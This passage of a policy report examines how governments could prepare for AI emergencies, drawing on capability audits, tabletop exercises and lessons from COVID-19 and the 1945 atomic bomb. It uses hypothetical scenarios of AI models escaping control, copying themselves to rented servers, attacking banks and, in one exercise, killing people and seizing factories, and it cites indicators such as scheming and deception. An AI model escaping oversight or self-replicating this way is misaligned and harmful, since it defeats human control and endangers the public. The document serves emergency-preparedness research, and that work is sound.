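The scales are coarse because a handful of raters can agree on a rough order more reliably than on fine distinctions. Because timing also affects the ratings, raters go through the scenario step by step and stop at the first moment when action is needed, a well-meaning government would know that it should act, and the action could still work. For example, containing an escaped model is impossible before anyone notices the escape, and much less effective after a week of copying.

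Finally, the government chooses a decision rule for ranking capabilities. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability is at least partly effective and does not cause severe harm. A stricter rule counts only those in which it would change the course of the crisis. Suppose that, in a library of four scenarios, coordinating ministries helps in all four but is decisive in only one, while cutting off a model is decisive in two and irrelevant in the other two. If neither causes severe harm, coordination ranks higher under the no-regret rule, by four scenarios to two, and cutting off the model ranks higher under the stricter rule, by two to one.

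### A small pilot

Mengesha and colleagues found something similar when they tried the method themselves. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. Under the stricter rule, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, while containing deployment qualified in 32%, the highest share of any capability. A government could therefore start by organising its own response, which is cheap, before ministers agree on how much risk to accept.

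The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and the research team rated each at most twice. According to its ratings, governments would need to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance. Existing institutions could improvise more of the response to biological threats and cyberattacks than to loss of control or concentration of power.

Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of them "may effectively hold nothing". Under the assumptions of the earlier seven-link illustration, all 12 would work at once about 28% of the time.

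That conclusion is too strong for such a small pilot. One or two people decided that each capability was indispensable, and a yes-or-no answer can't capture partial success. A government that shut down half the copies of an escaped model might gain a week to find the rest. One scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", required none of the 13 capabilities, so either the list lacks something important or emergency response is the wrong approach to that problem.

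The method's main limit is that it maps what a crisis would require, not what any government has. The question about improvisation assumes a generically competent government, but Britain, for example, would find it harder than the United States to switch off a computer in Virginia. Mengesha and colleagues leave the audit of real governments to later work.

### An escaped model in Britain

A scenario shows what such an audit would involve. Suppose an unreleased American model copies itself to rented servers, some of them in a data centre near London. The developer notices on Monday evening. By Wednesday, copies of the model are disrupting payments at several British banks.

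One capability Britain would need is containing computing power, which here means isolating the rented servers. It applies from Monday, once the developer raises the alarm. A rater might, for example, call it necessary because the banks' own defences cannot remove the model. The rater might give it 3 for effectiveness on Monday but 2 by Wednesday, and 2 for externalities because other customers use the same servers. With these ratings, the capability would pass the no-regret rule. The rater would probably also mark it as impossible to improvise, because officials would need technical contacts and legal powers within hours.

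An auditor would next ask whether Britain has it, along with the other things the response depends on:

| Question | Public evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who would find out on Monday? | AISI depends on voluntary cooperation; the National Cyber Security Centre leads on cyber threats | Cannot tell whether the developer would call either |
| Who could explain the model's behaviour? | AISI has more than 100 technical staff | Yes, if the developer cooperates |
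| Who would bring ministers together? | The Cabinet Office's crisis directorate | Yes |
| Which department would lead? | The one with day-to-day responsibility for the subject | Cannot tell which that is |
| Could ministers force the cloud company to act? | A think tank found emergency powers over AI companies lacking in 2025 | Doubtful |
| Could technicians find every copy in Britain? | None | Cannot tell |
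| Who would deal with copies abroad? | Foreign governments and companies would have to help | Cannot tell how quickly |
| Have ministers practised this? | No published exercise | Cannot tell |

The fourth question is hard to answer. According to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), the department that normally handles a subject also leads the response to an emergency. If an escaped AI model attacked banks, that could be the science department, the Treasury or the Cabinet Office. Mengesha and colleagues found no one named as responsible for working out, across departments, what the government must be able to do about AI. A UK Parliament committee complained more broadly that it was unclear which departments were responsible for which aspects of national security.

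The UK Government may have an unpublished plan for an escaped AI model. In an update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry, it mentions internal plans for each catastrophic risk, which divide the work between the Cabinet Office and the lead department. But the government classes AI as a chronic risk, so outsiders can't assume that any of them covers this case.

*Preparing for AI security incidents*, published by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in September 2025, warned that the British government lacked the emergency powers to respond to a disaster involving AI, TIME reported. The think tank wanted officials to be able to compel technology companies to share information and to restrict public access to their models. The power to compel information would help on Monday evening, but restricting public access would not, because the public never had access to this model. Ministers would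 need power over the cloud company instead.

Parliament may already have narrowed this gap. A bill to strengthen cyber security rules was at report stage in the House of Commons in May 2026, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. The government is also reviewing the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, its general emergency law. An auditor would have to ask government lawyers whether the government could use either to give a data centre an order within hours.

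### The government's own audit

Britain already audits its capabilities through the National Capabilities Assessment, which compares what departments can do with the reasonable worst-case scenarios used in government planning. The 2026 edition covered 23 response capabilities, and for the first time a dedicated team challenged the results, with support from the Government Office for Science. The Cabinet Office reports that the government is now acting on the "systemic findings", but the assessment is internal and the public does not know what they are.

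Mengesha and colleagues call this assessment the only current route for Britain to prepare for a sudden AI emergency. It can serve that purpose only if someone supplies a suitable scenario. The assessment could test 23 capabilities well, perhaps including restoring power and treating mass casualties, without anyone asking who can disconnect a model that is still spreading. The Cabinet Office's account of AI concentrates on jobs, cyberattacks, deepfakes and social trust.

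The government has good reason to keep some of the results secret, because a list of failures would help an attacker, but it has less reason to hide the scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues point out that allies can exchange a scenario library without revealing secrets, because it describes threats rather than intelligence. The government could similarly publish which AI scenarios it has tested without disclosing the weaknesses. A parliamentary committee has already urged it not to be "unduly opaque" about security.

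The Centre for Long-Term Resilience starts from the powers that an AI emergency would require, while the National Capabilities Assessment starts from the capabilities that departments already maintain. In October 2025, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, outlined a response plan specifically for loss of control over AI. The plan suits officials who need to know what to do about that one danger, but a finance minister could not use it to judge whether the same preparations would also help against stolen model weights or a pandemic.

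### The American audit of 2024

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is an early audit of the US federal government. It examines how the government might detect danger, and what it could do, in three scenarios: loss of control after AI speeds up AI research, the theft of model weights by a foreign state, and the use of a published model to develop biological weapons. Mengesha and colleagues, however, describe the audit as covering one class of threat.

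In the first scenario, a company uses its new model to automate research. The safety team asks for a pause, but the company's leaders refuse because a less careful rival might catch up. Few employees still understand the experiments, and earlier versions of the model designed most of the security. Wasil and colleagues want the government to intervene before this point. They recommend that within 48 hours of the first warning signs, it halt development, secure the weights, and bring together AI and national security experts. Their list doesn't specify which law would allow officials to order the halt, which the British audit would have to establish.

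Wasil and colleagues made ten recommendations, including regular interviews with developers' employees, a hotline staffed by people who would recognise an AI emergency, resident inspectors inside companies, a dedicated emergency unit and regular drills. Interviews would help because employees often notice a new capability first. In the scenario, worried researchers don't know whom in government to contact.

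Since July 2024, President Trump has revoked President Biden's executive order, which required companies to report the test results the audit relied on. States have partly filled the gap. California's reporting law has applied since January 2026, and New York's will apply from January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues warn that such laws depend on a government that can act on the reports it receives.

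Legislators have also taken up loss of control. According to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), it appears in California's law, a US Senate bill and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but policymakers still lack a shared, usable understanding of the term. The Future Society, a nonprofit that runs exercises with federal officials and congressional staff to test existing AI laws against security crises, calls on the United States to build playbooks for AI failures.

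The first scenario has since become less hypothetical. In it, an AI assistant had made one company's research two to three times as fast before the crisis began. METR's estimate for Anthropic, about twice the earlier pace, is close to that, though the two figures measure slightly different things. A government that treated the 2024 scenario as distant now has less time for the recommended drills.

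### When to act, and what to do next

Ministers cannot tell from a list of capabilities when to use them, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not supply a trigger. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for starting an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning indicators, including scheming, manipulation and deception. These would help officials notice a trend, but models already show some of this behaviour in laboratories, so if the first sign of deception triggered an emergency response, the response would start immediately. A usable trigger has to combine the behaviour with the system's access, for instance deception by a model that can rent its own servers.

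Planning has also concentrated on prevention. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that very little work addresses what to do after a system begins operating outside human control, and proposes a framework of response (containing the system and neutralising the threat) and resilience (preparing infrastructure and institutions so that an incident is less likely to become a catastrophe). Resilience is valuable even to a government that doubts it could contain such a system, since banks and hospitals with independent backups would also survive an ordinary cyberattack.

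### What officials did in exercises

Tabletop exercises are an inexpensive way to find gaps in plans that may look complete until people have to use them. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, 2026) explains that small groups work through a realistic scenario under time pressure, without the elaborate simulated networks that technical exercises need. People whose jobs don't involve working on computer networks can therefore take part.

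RAND has run hundreds of such simulations about AGI for policymakers, industry leaders and others. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the best documented, the "Robot Insurgency" scenario, which RAND ran four times from spring 2025. Players played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation.

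In the first turn, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, have spread around the world, and are taking over factories.

Every group wanted to know first whether China was behind the attack, because much of their response depended on the answer. If it was, players favoured preparing to deter or pre-empt Chinese action near Taiwan. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, but some actions made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

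Every group also wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, and doubted that the government could. In the second turn, all four said a back channel to Beijing, set up beforehand, would help. Ideas for fighting the AI ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics and could do more damage than the attack.

This is weaker evidence about the American government than the roles suggest. Of the 50 players, only 17 were current or former officials, and 11 of those played in the same session. The third session had one official and 11 analysts. The officials had relevant experience, since they included former deputy secretaries and current staff from departments such as State, Treasury and Commerce. But a group of analysts can't show how the real committee would behave.

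For their own *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger series of ten exercises on biological threats with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus starts a pandemic while states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. Players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. Their choices depended partly on whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them.

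The most recent published exercises involved European governments. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which RAND Europe developed with AISI and the Canadian institute Mila. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members whose government had publicly backed and funded the developer of FlowGPT, a fictional model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, which removed the ministers' leverage over the first developer.

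Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis instead of responding to it. They depended on the developer's own account of the risk, and acting against a company the state had promoted meant admitting a failure of governance. This gives some concrete support to the theoretical worry that governments which host AI companies have a motive to misread what they learn. Shamir and colleagues report only what the three sessions had in common, so their findings can't be used to rank the three governments.

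Across different scenarios, American and European players both found that companies held the technical knowledge they needed, and both wanted channels to other governments to be in place before a crisis. RAND helped run both series, though, and used the same two-turn format.

### The designer's hand

The people who design an exercise partly determine its findings. The Robot Insurgency scenario did not reveal the attacker's identity in the first turn, which helps explain why attribution became the players' main concern. Its designers also set out to learn which capabilities and playbooks players wanted, and the players asked for several of each, including a detailed response plan. Boudreaux and Michael Vermeer, two of the four people who wrote up the exercise, also worked on RAND's outline of such a plan, published the same month.

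The findings may still be right. The United States may indeed lack a plan, and players disagreed about matters the designers had not settled for them, such as whether to encourage civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous. But an exercise that starts with a disaster can't show whether officials would recognise one. Designers could test this by including a false alarm, in which the best decision is to wait, or by asking someone sceptical of loss of control to write the scenario.

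Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game dating from 2018, lets players explore how AI might develop and is openly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), its developers hoped it would reveal critical decision points, educate players and promote shared visions of beneficial AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws lessons from 43 games, but its evidence is what three senior facilitators told an expert interviewer. Facilitators who run a game to warn people about a danger may best remember the sessions in which that danger appeared. The game is probably better as training than as a measure of how governments behave.

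### Decisions without consequences

Players also know that nobody will suffer if they are wrong. A participant in a NATO simulation told the *Financial Times* that a game does not create the real conditions of war, which are "very emotional". In an exercise, a minister can shut down half the country's data centres without taking calls from company directors or endangering patients in hospitals that depend on the servers.

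Exercises are better at exposing gaps in ministers' knowledge than at predicting how ministers will act under pressure. Ministers who can't name the law that lets them disconnect a server, even with two calm hours to discuss it, are unlikely to know it in a real emergency. But those who order the disconnection without hesitation in an exercise might still refuse in an emergency if they would lose their jobs over it. Fear could also make a minister who hesitated in the exercise act sooner.

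### Running the same crisis again

A single exercise can't show whether a result came from the scenario or from the habits of the people in the room. One confident general may persuade everyone to blame China. Repeating the exercise helps, but four runs are still few. The formula for a model that fails every attempt at a task also applies to groups that all reach the same conclusion. After four unanimous runs, the share of similar groups that would agree could still be as low as 47%, and after ten it could be as low as 74%. So although every group wanted a back channel to Beijing, half of all similar groups might not ask for one. The calculation also assumes that the groups are random and the exercise is identical each time, but RAND adjusted the scenario slightly between runs.

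Repeating an exercise is more informative when designers change one thing at a time. Smith and colleagues plan runs in which players can quickly identify the attacker, or in which the government has already invested in protecting infrastructure. Suppose nine out of ten groups choose a workable response in the first turn when they can quickly identify the attacker, compared with two out of ten when they can't. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap, so a government would have good reason to spend money on identifying attackers quickly. The European Leadership Network recommends experimental wargames to learn how AI influences people who make decisions about nuclear weapons.

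The most useful repeat exercise for assessing a particular government would involve the same offices a year later. Britain has the capacity to do this. Its Exercise PEGASUS, the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history, brought together national departments, devolved governments and local responders over three main days, and its early findings informed a new pandemic strategy in March 2026. An AI version could start with the model in the data centre near London. If officials could not say who had the power to disconnect it, the organisers could ask again the following year, preferably questioning those officials' successors.

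## How governments performed in earlier crises

Real crises show how ministers decide when their mistakes have consequences, which exercises can't. If governments that handle one emergency well tend to handle the next one well, their records would be a good guide to how well they would decide about AI. COVID-19 is the best test of this because assessors had scored almost every country's preparedness a few months before the virus appeared.

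### The ranking of 2019

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security nonprofit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index in October 2019. It scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 in six categories: preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding to them, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the "risk environment", which includes political stability, effective government and public confidence. NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) reports an average score of 40.2.

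The United States ranked first in the Global Health Security Index with a score of 83.5, and the United Kingdom ranked second with 77.9, according to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*. The United States' lowest rank in any category was 19th, for risk environment. As COVID-19 began to spread, the World Economic Forum (2020) reported that China had ranked 51st with 48.2.

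Countries did not fare in this order during the pandemic. *The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle* notes that the American death rate from COVID-19 was more than twice the global average, while Norway, Vietnam and Uruguay ranked lower for preparedness but fared better. NTI replied in *Risky Business* that people had misunderstood the American score, since the index's main finding was that every country had important gaps. That explains why the highest-scoring country could still suffer badly, but not why it suffered more than countries with lower scores.

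### Comparing scores with deaths

Within months, researchers began testing the index, mostly with the correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. If preparation saved lives, *r* between scores and deaths should be negative. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared scores with deaths per million in the first half of 2020 and found an *r* of 0.31, so better-prepared countries tended to have slightly more deaths. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) reached a similarly negative conclusion about the index among the wealthy countries of the OECD. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) reported that most tests published by then had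 concluded that the index failed.

These early tests had serious flaws. A country with many laboratories identifies more of its COVID-19 deaths, so good preparation can make its figures look worse. Rich countries also tend to have older populations, and the virus was far more dangerous to old people. Results also depend on when the test is done. For major EU countries and the United Kingdom, Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found an *r* of 0.52 early in the pandemic, no correlation by the end of 2020, and −0.55 by July 2021.

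Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both under-reporting and age. Instead of official COVID-19 deaths they used *excess deaths*, the number of deaths from all causes above what earlier years would lead one to expect. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at American rates:

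mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ sum over age groups of (American death rate × population)

An invented example shows why this matters. Two countries each have 10 million people, with 2 million over 65 in the older country and 500,000 in the younger one. At assumed American rates of 1,000 deaths per 100,000 people over 65 and 50 per 100,000 younger people, the expected deaths are 24,000 in the older country and 9,750 in the younger one. If the older country has 36,000 excess deaths and the younger one 19,500, the older country has lost nearly twice as many people. But it has done better for its age structure, because its excess deaths are 1.5 times its expected deaths, compared with 2.0 times in the younger country.

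Across 183 countries, index scores had a slight positive correlation with excess death rates (0.11) before adjustment for age and a negative one (−0.39) after it. With national income held constant, each extra five points on the index was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower, compared with a world average of 1.79. The 2019 and 2021 editions of the index gave almost the same result, so the finding does not depend on scores revised after the pandemic began.

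A later study, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, shows that the relationship between preparedness scores and deaths changed direction as the data were adjusted. Countries with higher scores had slightly more reported deaths 300 days after their first case. After an adjustment for missing data, there was no clear relationship. After a further adjustment for age, deaths were about 10% lower for each 10% increase in the index, though the uncertainty interval reached zero.

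| Study | Countries | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haider and colleagues | Worldwide | Reported deaths per million, early 2020 | Weak correlation, in the wrong direction |
| Goldschmidt | Major EU countries and the UK | Reported deaths per person, to July 2021 | Wrong direction at first, later the expected one |
| Ledesma and colleagues | 183 | Excess deaths adjusted for age, 2020–2021 | Higher scores, fewer deaths |
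| Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* | 177 | Infections per person, and deaths per infection, to September 2021 | No meaningful association |
| Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index* | 142 non-islands, 47 islands | Excess deaths adjusted for age, 2020–2021 | Higher scores, fewer deaths, but not on islands |
| Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* | 59 | Excess deaths, 2020–2024 | Higher scores, fewer deaths in 2020–2021, but mostly not among countries at a similar level of development |

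### How much the scores predicted

The favourable result depends on the source of the excess-death estimates. Ledesma and colleagues found the relationship using estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle, but it disappeared when they used those of the World Health Organization (WHO) or The Economist. They point out that the other two sets rely more on reported deaths. But many countries don't register deaths reliably, so every estimate of excess deaths comes partly from a statistical model, and nobody can be sure which is closest to the truth. NTI, which publishes the index, also helped to lead the study, according to NTI's *New study shows robust pandemic preparedness strongly linked to lower COVID-19 mortality*. Its involvement doesn't justify dismissing the result, but it does make replication by others more valuable.

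Boyd and colleagues, public health researchers in New Zealand, separated islands from other places because an island can close its borders more easily. Elsewhere, after controlling for income and corruption, a place with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect about 27 fewer if its score were ten points higher. On islands, the score made no detectable difference, but mortality averaged 59 per 100,000, compared with 193 elsewhere. The researchers count the United Kingdom as an island, although it did not close its borders the way New Zealand did.

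The hardest problem is separating the effect of preparation from that of wealth. In Jang and colleagues' sample, advanced economies had higher average scores than emerging ones (58 versus 47) and fewer excess deaths. Pooling the two groups therefore produces a correlation even if preparation has no effect within either. When they analysed the groups separately, the relationship was not statistically significant in most years. This suggests that the index partly measures how rich and well run a country is. It doesn't prove that preparation was useless, because splitting 59 countries into two groups makes any real effect harder to detect.

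That limits what such scores can reveal about AI. Many of the governments worth comparing are wealthy, and the evidence that the index can be used to distinguish between wealthy countries is mixed. Goldschmidt found the expected relationship in Europe by July 2021, but Jang and colleagues found no clear one among advanced economies in most years. The United States had only the 41st-lowest mortality ratio of the 57 high-income countries studied by Ledesma and colleagues. They attribute this to states following different strategies, early rules that slowed the use of diagnostic tests, and mixed messages to the public. The American government had excellent laboratories in 2020 but could not get tests out of them quickly. AI readiness indices are even weaker evidence, since they mostly measure something other than how well governments handle severe risks.

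### Trust and compliance

Bollyky and colleagues used infection and death estimates from the same institute in Seattle but found that the index didn't help explain how countries fared. They adjusted infection rates for conditions that governments can't easily change, such as altitude, season and national income, and deaths per infection for age and health. They then compared the adjusted rates with 28 indicators, including preparedness scores, hospital beds, corruption and trust.

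Countries where people trusted their government, and especially where they trusted one another, had fewer infections. If the relationship is causal, the world would have had 13% fewer infections if people in every country had trusted their government at least as much as Danes do, and 40% fewer if they had trusted one another at least as much as Danes do. Among middle-income and high-income countries, those with more trust also had higher vaccination rates. Trust made no clear difference to the share of infected people who died.

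The relationship between trust and infections may not be causal. Trust between people is lower in countries with more inequality and corruption, and either of these could be the real cause of higher infection rates. Bollyky and colleagues could not explain about 60% of the variation in infections with their background factors, and they say their study was not designed to identify causes.

Even if trust did reduce infections, it probably did so because governments needed millions of people to stay at home, wear masks and accept a vaccine. To stop a training run, a government needs the cooperation of one company and perhaps a cloud provider. Public trust would matter more after an AI disaster, for instance if a government asked people to disconnect their devices or stop using online banking. Before a disaster, the trust that matters is between officials and the engineers who first notice a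 problem, and no pandemic survey measured that.

### Democracies, autocracies and missing deaths

Bollyky and colleagues found no significant association between electoral democracy and either infections or deaths per infection. Vietnam, a one-party state, and Taiwan, a democracy, both did well at preventing infections. So COVID-19 gives little support to the idea that one type of regime is better in every emergency.

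These comparisons depend on honest counting, and governments that control the press find it easier to hide deaths. Chinese authorities reported about 60,000 COVID-19 deaths in hospitals in the five weeks after they abandoned strict controls in December 2022, while outside researchers estimated that well over a million people died in that wave. Excess deaths are harder to hide than COVID-19 deaths, but a government can stop publishing figures for deaths from all causes. Democracies can also count deaths poorly. The WHO estimated that India had 4.7 million excess deaths by the end of 2021, about ten times its official COVID-19 toll, though the Indian government disputed the estimate.

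The end date of a study's data matters as much. Bollyky and colleagues' data end in September 2021, when China had the lowest estimated infection rate in the world, at 1 per 1,000 people. By January 2023, most of the Chinese population had caught the virus. An assessment of China's government that stopped in September 2021 would be very different from one that included the later period, when the government lifted restrictions while many old people were still not fully vaccinated.

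In the first weeks of the pandemic, China's political system delayed warnings about the virus and then made a drastic response possible, which fits both parts of the theory about autocracies. On 3 January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a SARS-like illness. On 23 January, the government closed off the city of 11 million people almost overnight. A similar delay could do more harm with AI, because closing a data centre achieves little once copies of a model are elsewhere.

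### Britain's plan for influenza

Death rates are weak evidence of how a government reached its decisions. Public inquiries can provide better evidence because they read the documents and question the people involved. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, examined British preparations from June 2009 to January 2020. The inquiry could compel people to hand over evidence, and for this report it obtained more than 200 witness statements and heard from 68 witnesses.

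Hallett, a former judge who chairs the inquiry, noted that in 2019 people in Britain and abroad widely believed the country was among the best prepared. Britain had the second-highest score on the Global Health Security Index, which was part of the evidence for this belief. Hallett concluded that the country was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report* says Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", as quoted in City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry*. Britain's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was about influenza. The chair's statement on the report describes the strategy as outdated and hard to adapt, and says the government never properly tested it. When the pandemic came, ministers neither applied nor adapted the strategy, and eventually abandoned it.

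Planning for flu shaped what the British government had ready. Planners expected a flu pandemic to spread too fast to stop, so they concentrated on coping with its effects. A coronavirus spreads more slowly than flu from one person to the next, which gives officials a better chance to find infected people and isolate them. Britain had no system for mass testing and contact tracing that it could expand quickly, so it had to build one during the emergency.

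The risk register of the time reinforced this. Its public 2017 edition allowed for up to 750,000 deaths in an influenza pandemic, but only about 100 from any other new infectious disease. Officials had assessed the right kind of danger but made the scenario so mild that nobody had a reason to prepare for it. A department could make the same mistake when assessing the risk of an escaped AI model.

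It was reasonable for Britain to prioritise flu, which had caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. But preparing for almost nothing else was much harder to defend after outbreaks of two dangerous coronaviruses, SARS in 2003 and MERS from 2012. In 2016 Britain held an exercise about MERS, which raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing. The government was also warned that year that it could not cope with a severe pandemic, but it failed to learn the lessons, according to The Independent's *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*.

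### Advice that nobody challenged

The UK Covid inquiry found that ministers received too narrow a range of scientific advice and failed to challenge the advice they did get. It did not find that they had ignored their scientists. Civil Service World's *Covid inquiry groupthink and churn fuelled UK governments poor pandemic response* (2024) reports that the inquiry called groupthink among officials, experts and ministers a "systemic flaw", and found that much of the memory of earlier exercises had been lost because ministers and civil servants changed so often.

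Governments may need to do more than bring experts closer to power. Britain's senior medical and scientific advisers had good access to ministers, but access is of limited use if all the advisers share an assumption and the minister doesn't know enough to question it. The same could happen with AI if every briefing came from people who had learned to evaluate models at the same two or three companies.

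The Covid inquiry recommended using *red teams* of outside experts to challenge plans before the government relies on them. It also called for a single independent body, set up by law, to advise on preparedness for every kind of major emergency (Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*). Such a body could preserve the lessons of exercises when ministers change. But if it were the only source of advice, it could repeat the earlier groupthink, so the red teams would need to come from outside it.

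### The atomic bomb in 1945

Pandemics are a poor guide to how governments decide about a technology they can choose to use. The decision to drop the atomic bomb is a closer parallel, and historians have most of the documents about it.

Harry Truman became US president on 12 April 1945, when Franklin Roosevelt died. He had been vice-president for less than three months, and Roosevelt had not told him about the Manhattan Project, the secret programme to build an atomic bomb. Truman had nearly discovered it in 1943 while leading a Senate investigation into military spending, but Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him not to look into it. Stimson mentioned the project to him on his first evening as president. On 25 April, Stimson and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, briefed him properly. The United States bombed Hiroshima less than fifteen weeks later.

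In May, Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise on the bomb. Its eight members were mostly senior officials, but included three scientists who had helped run wartime research. A separate panel of four physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, advised the committee. On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, with a war plant surrounded by workers' homes as the target. James Byrnes, the president's representative on the committee, took the recommendation to Truman that day.

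Some scientists at the project's laboratory in Chicago disagreed. In a report dated 11 June, a group led by the physicist James Franck argued that a surprise attack would make it much harder to control nuclear weapons internationally, and proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. Franck took the report to Washington but did not see Stimson, and left it with an assistant. There is no good evidence that Truman read it. In July, 70 scientists signed a petition organised by Leo Szilard, one of Franck's co-authors. It passed through Groves's office and reached Stimson's only on 1 August, while Truman was abroad.

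But the idea of a demonstration did reach influential people. The panel of four physicists considered it and reported on 16 June that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. They also wrote that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military problems the bomb raised. Later that month Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, disagreed with the committee's majority and argued for warning Japan before using the bomb.

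Secrecy meant that Truman, who had final authority, started with almost no knowledge of the project and had little time to learn about it. Dissenting scientists could reach him only through the managers of the project they were criticising. The record does not show that Truman would have decided differently after reading the Franck Report, because advisers he trusted had weighed its main proposal and rejected it. Secrecy also failed to hide the project from the Soviet Union, whose spies had been reporting on it for years before Truman's briefing.

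Restricting information also made it harder to settle a disagreement about how soon the Soviet Union could build a bomb. Groves thought it might need 20 years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the scientists on the committee, had told Stimson in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Stimson had received the better estimate, but few people outside the project knew enough to help him choose between the two.

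### Good decisions and good outcomes

Knowing that the Soviet test came in 1949 makes Groves's forecast look foolish. This effect, called *hindsight bias*, is a general problem with judging past decisions. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, giving different groups different endings, and asked everyone how likely each outcome had been. People rated an outcome as more likely if they believed it had happened, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know.

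A related error is to judge a decision by its result. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that people rated the same medical decision as better reasoned when the patient survived than when the patient died. People would probably also overrate a minister's decision to let a company release a dangerous model if it happened to cause no harm. They may think a minister timid for delaying a model that turned out to be harmless, even if the evidence at the time justified the delay.

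The result of a single crisis is usually weak evidence of how well a government made decisions. Suppose careful governments avoid disaster in 90% of crises and careless ones in 70%, and an observer thinks a particular government is equally likely to be either (all the figures are invented). If it avoids disaster once, the chance that it is careful rises only to 56% (90 ÷ (90 + 70)). If disaster strikes, the chance falls to 25% (10 ÷ (10 + 30)). Failure is more informative than success here, but careful governments would still fail in one crisis in ten. Five successes in a row, if they were independent, would raise the chance only to about 78%, and few governments have faced five comparable crises.

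Documents from before a crisis offer some protection against hindsight. The British government's 2016 warning is strong evidence against the government because it predates COVID-19. By contrast, the inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, cited modelling which suggested that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. That figure helps to measure the harm caused by the delay, but judging whether the delay was unreasonable also requires knowing what advisers told ministers that week and how sure they were.

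### What carries over to AI

An AI crisis would pose three of the problems that governments faced in the Covid-19 pandemic. The first is speed. If infections double every three days, a week's delay multiplies them by 2^(7/3), or about five. An AI system that copies itself could spread faster than that, and ministers used to waiting for the next weekly meeting would struggle as they did in March 2020. The second is scientific uncertainty, since officials had to act before they knew how deadly the virus was or how often people without symptoms passed it on. The third is dependence on experts whom ministers can't easily check. A government's record in handling these problems is relevant to AI, even though its death rate is a poor measure of that record.

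Private ownership of frontier AI models has no good equivalent in the coronavirus pandemic or the development of the atomic bomb. No company owned the virus, and the American government owned the bomb, paid the scientists and controlled the factories. Truman's problem was that officials did not share information freely within the government, whereas a government that wants to understand a frontier model must first get information from a private company.

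Governments also had earlier pandemics to learn from. South Korea expanded its testing quickly in early 2020 partly because a MERS outbreak in 2015 had exposed its weaknesses. Governments have no earlier loss-of-control disaster to learn from with AI. In this respect, AI is more like the atomic bomb in 1945, which nobody had used before.

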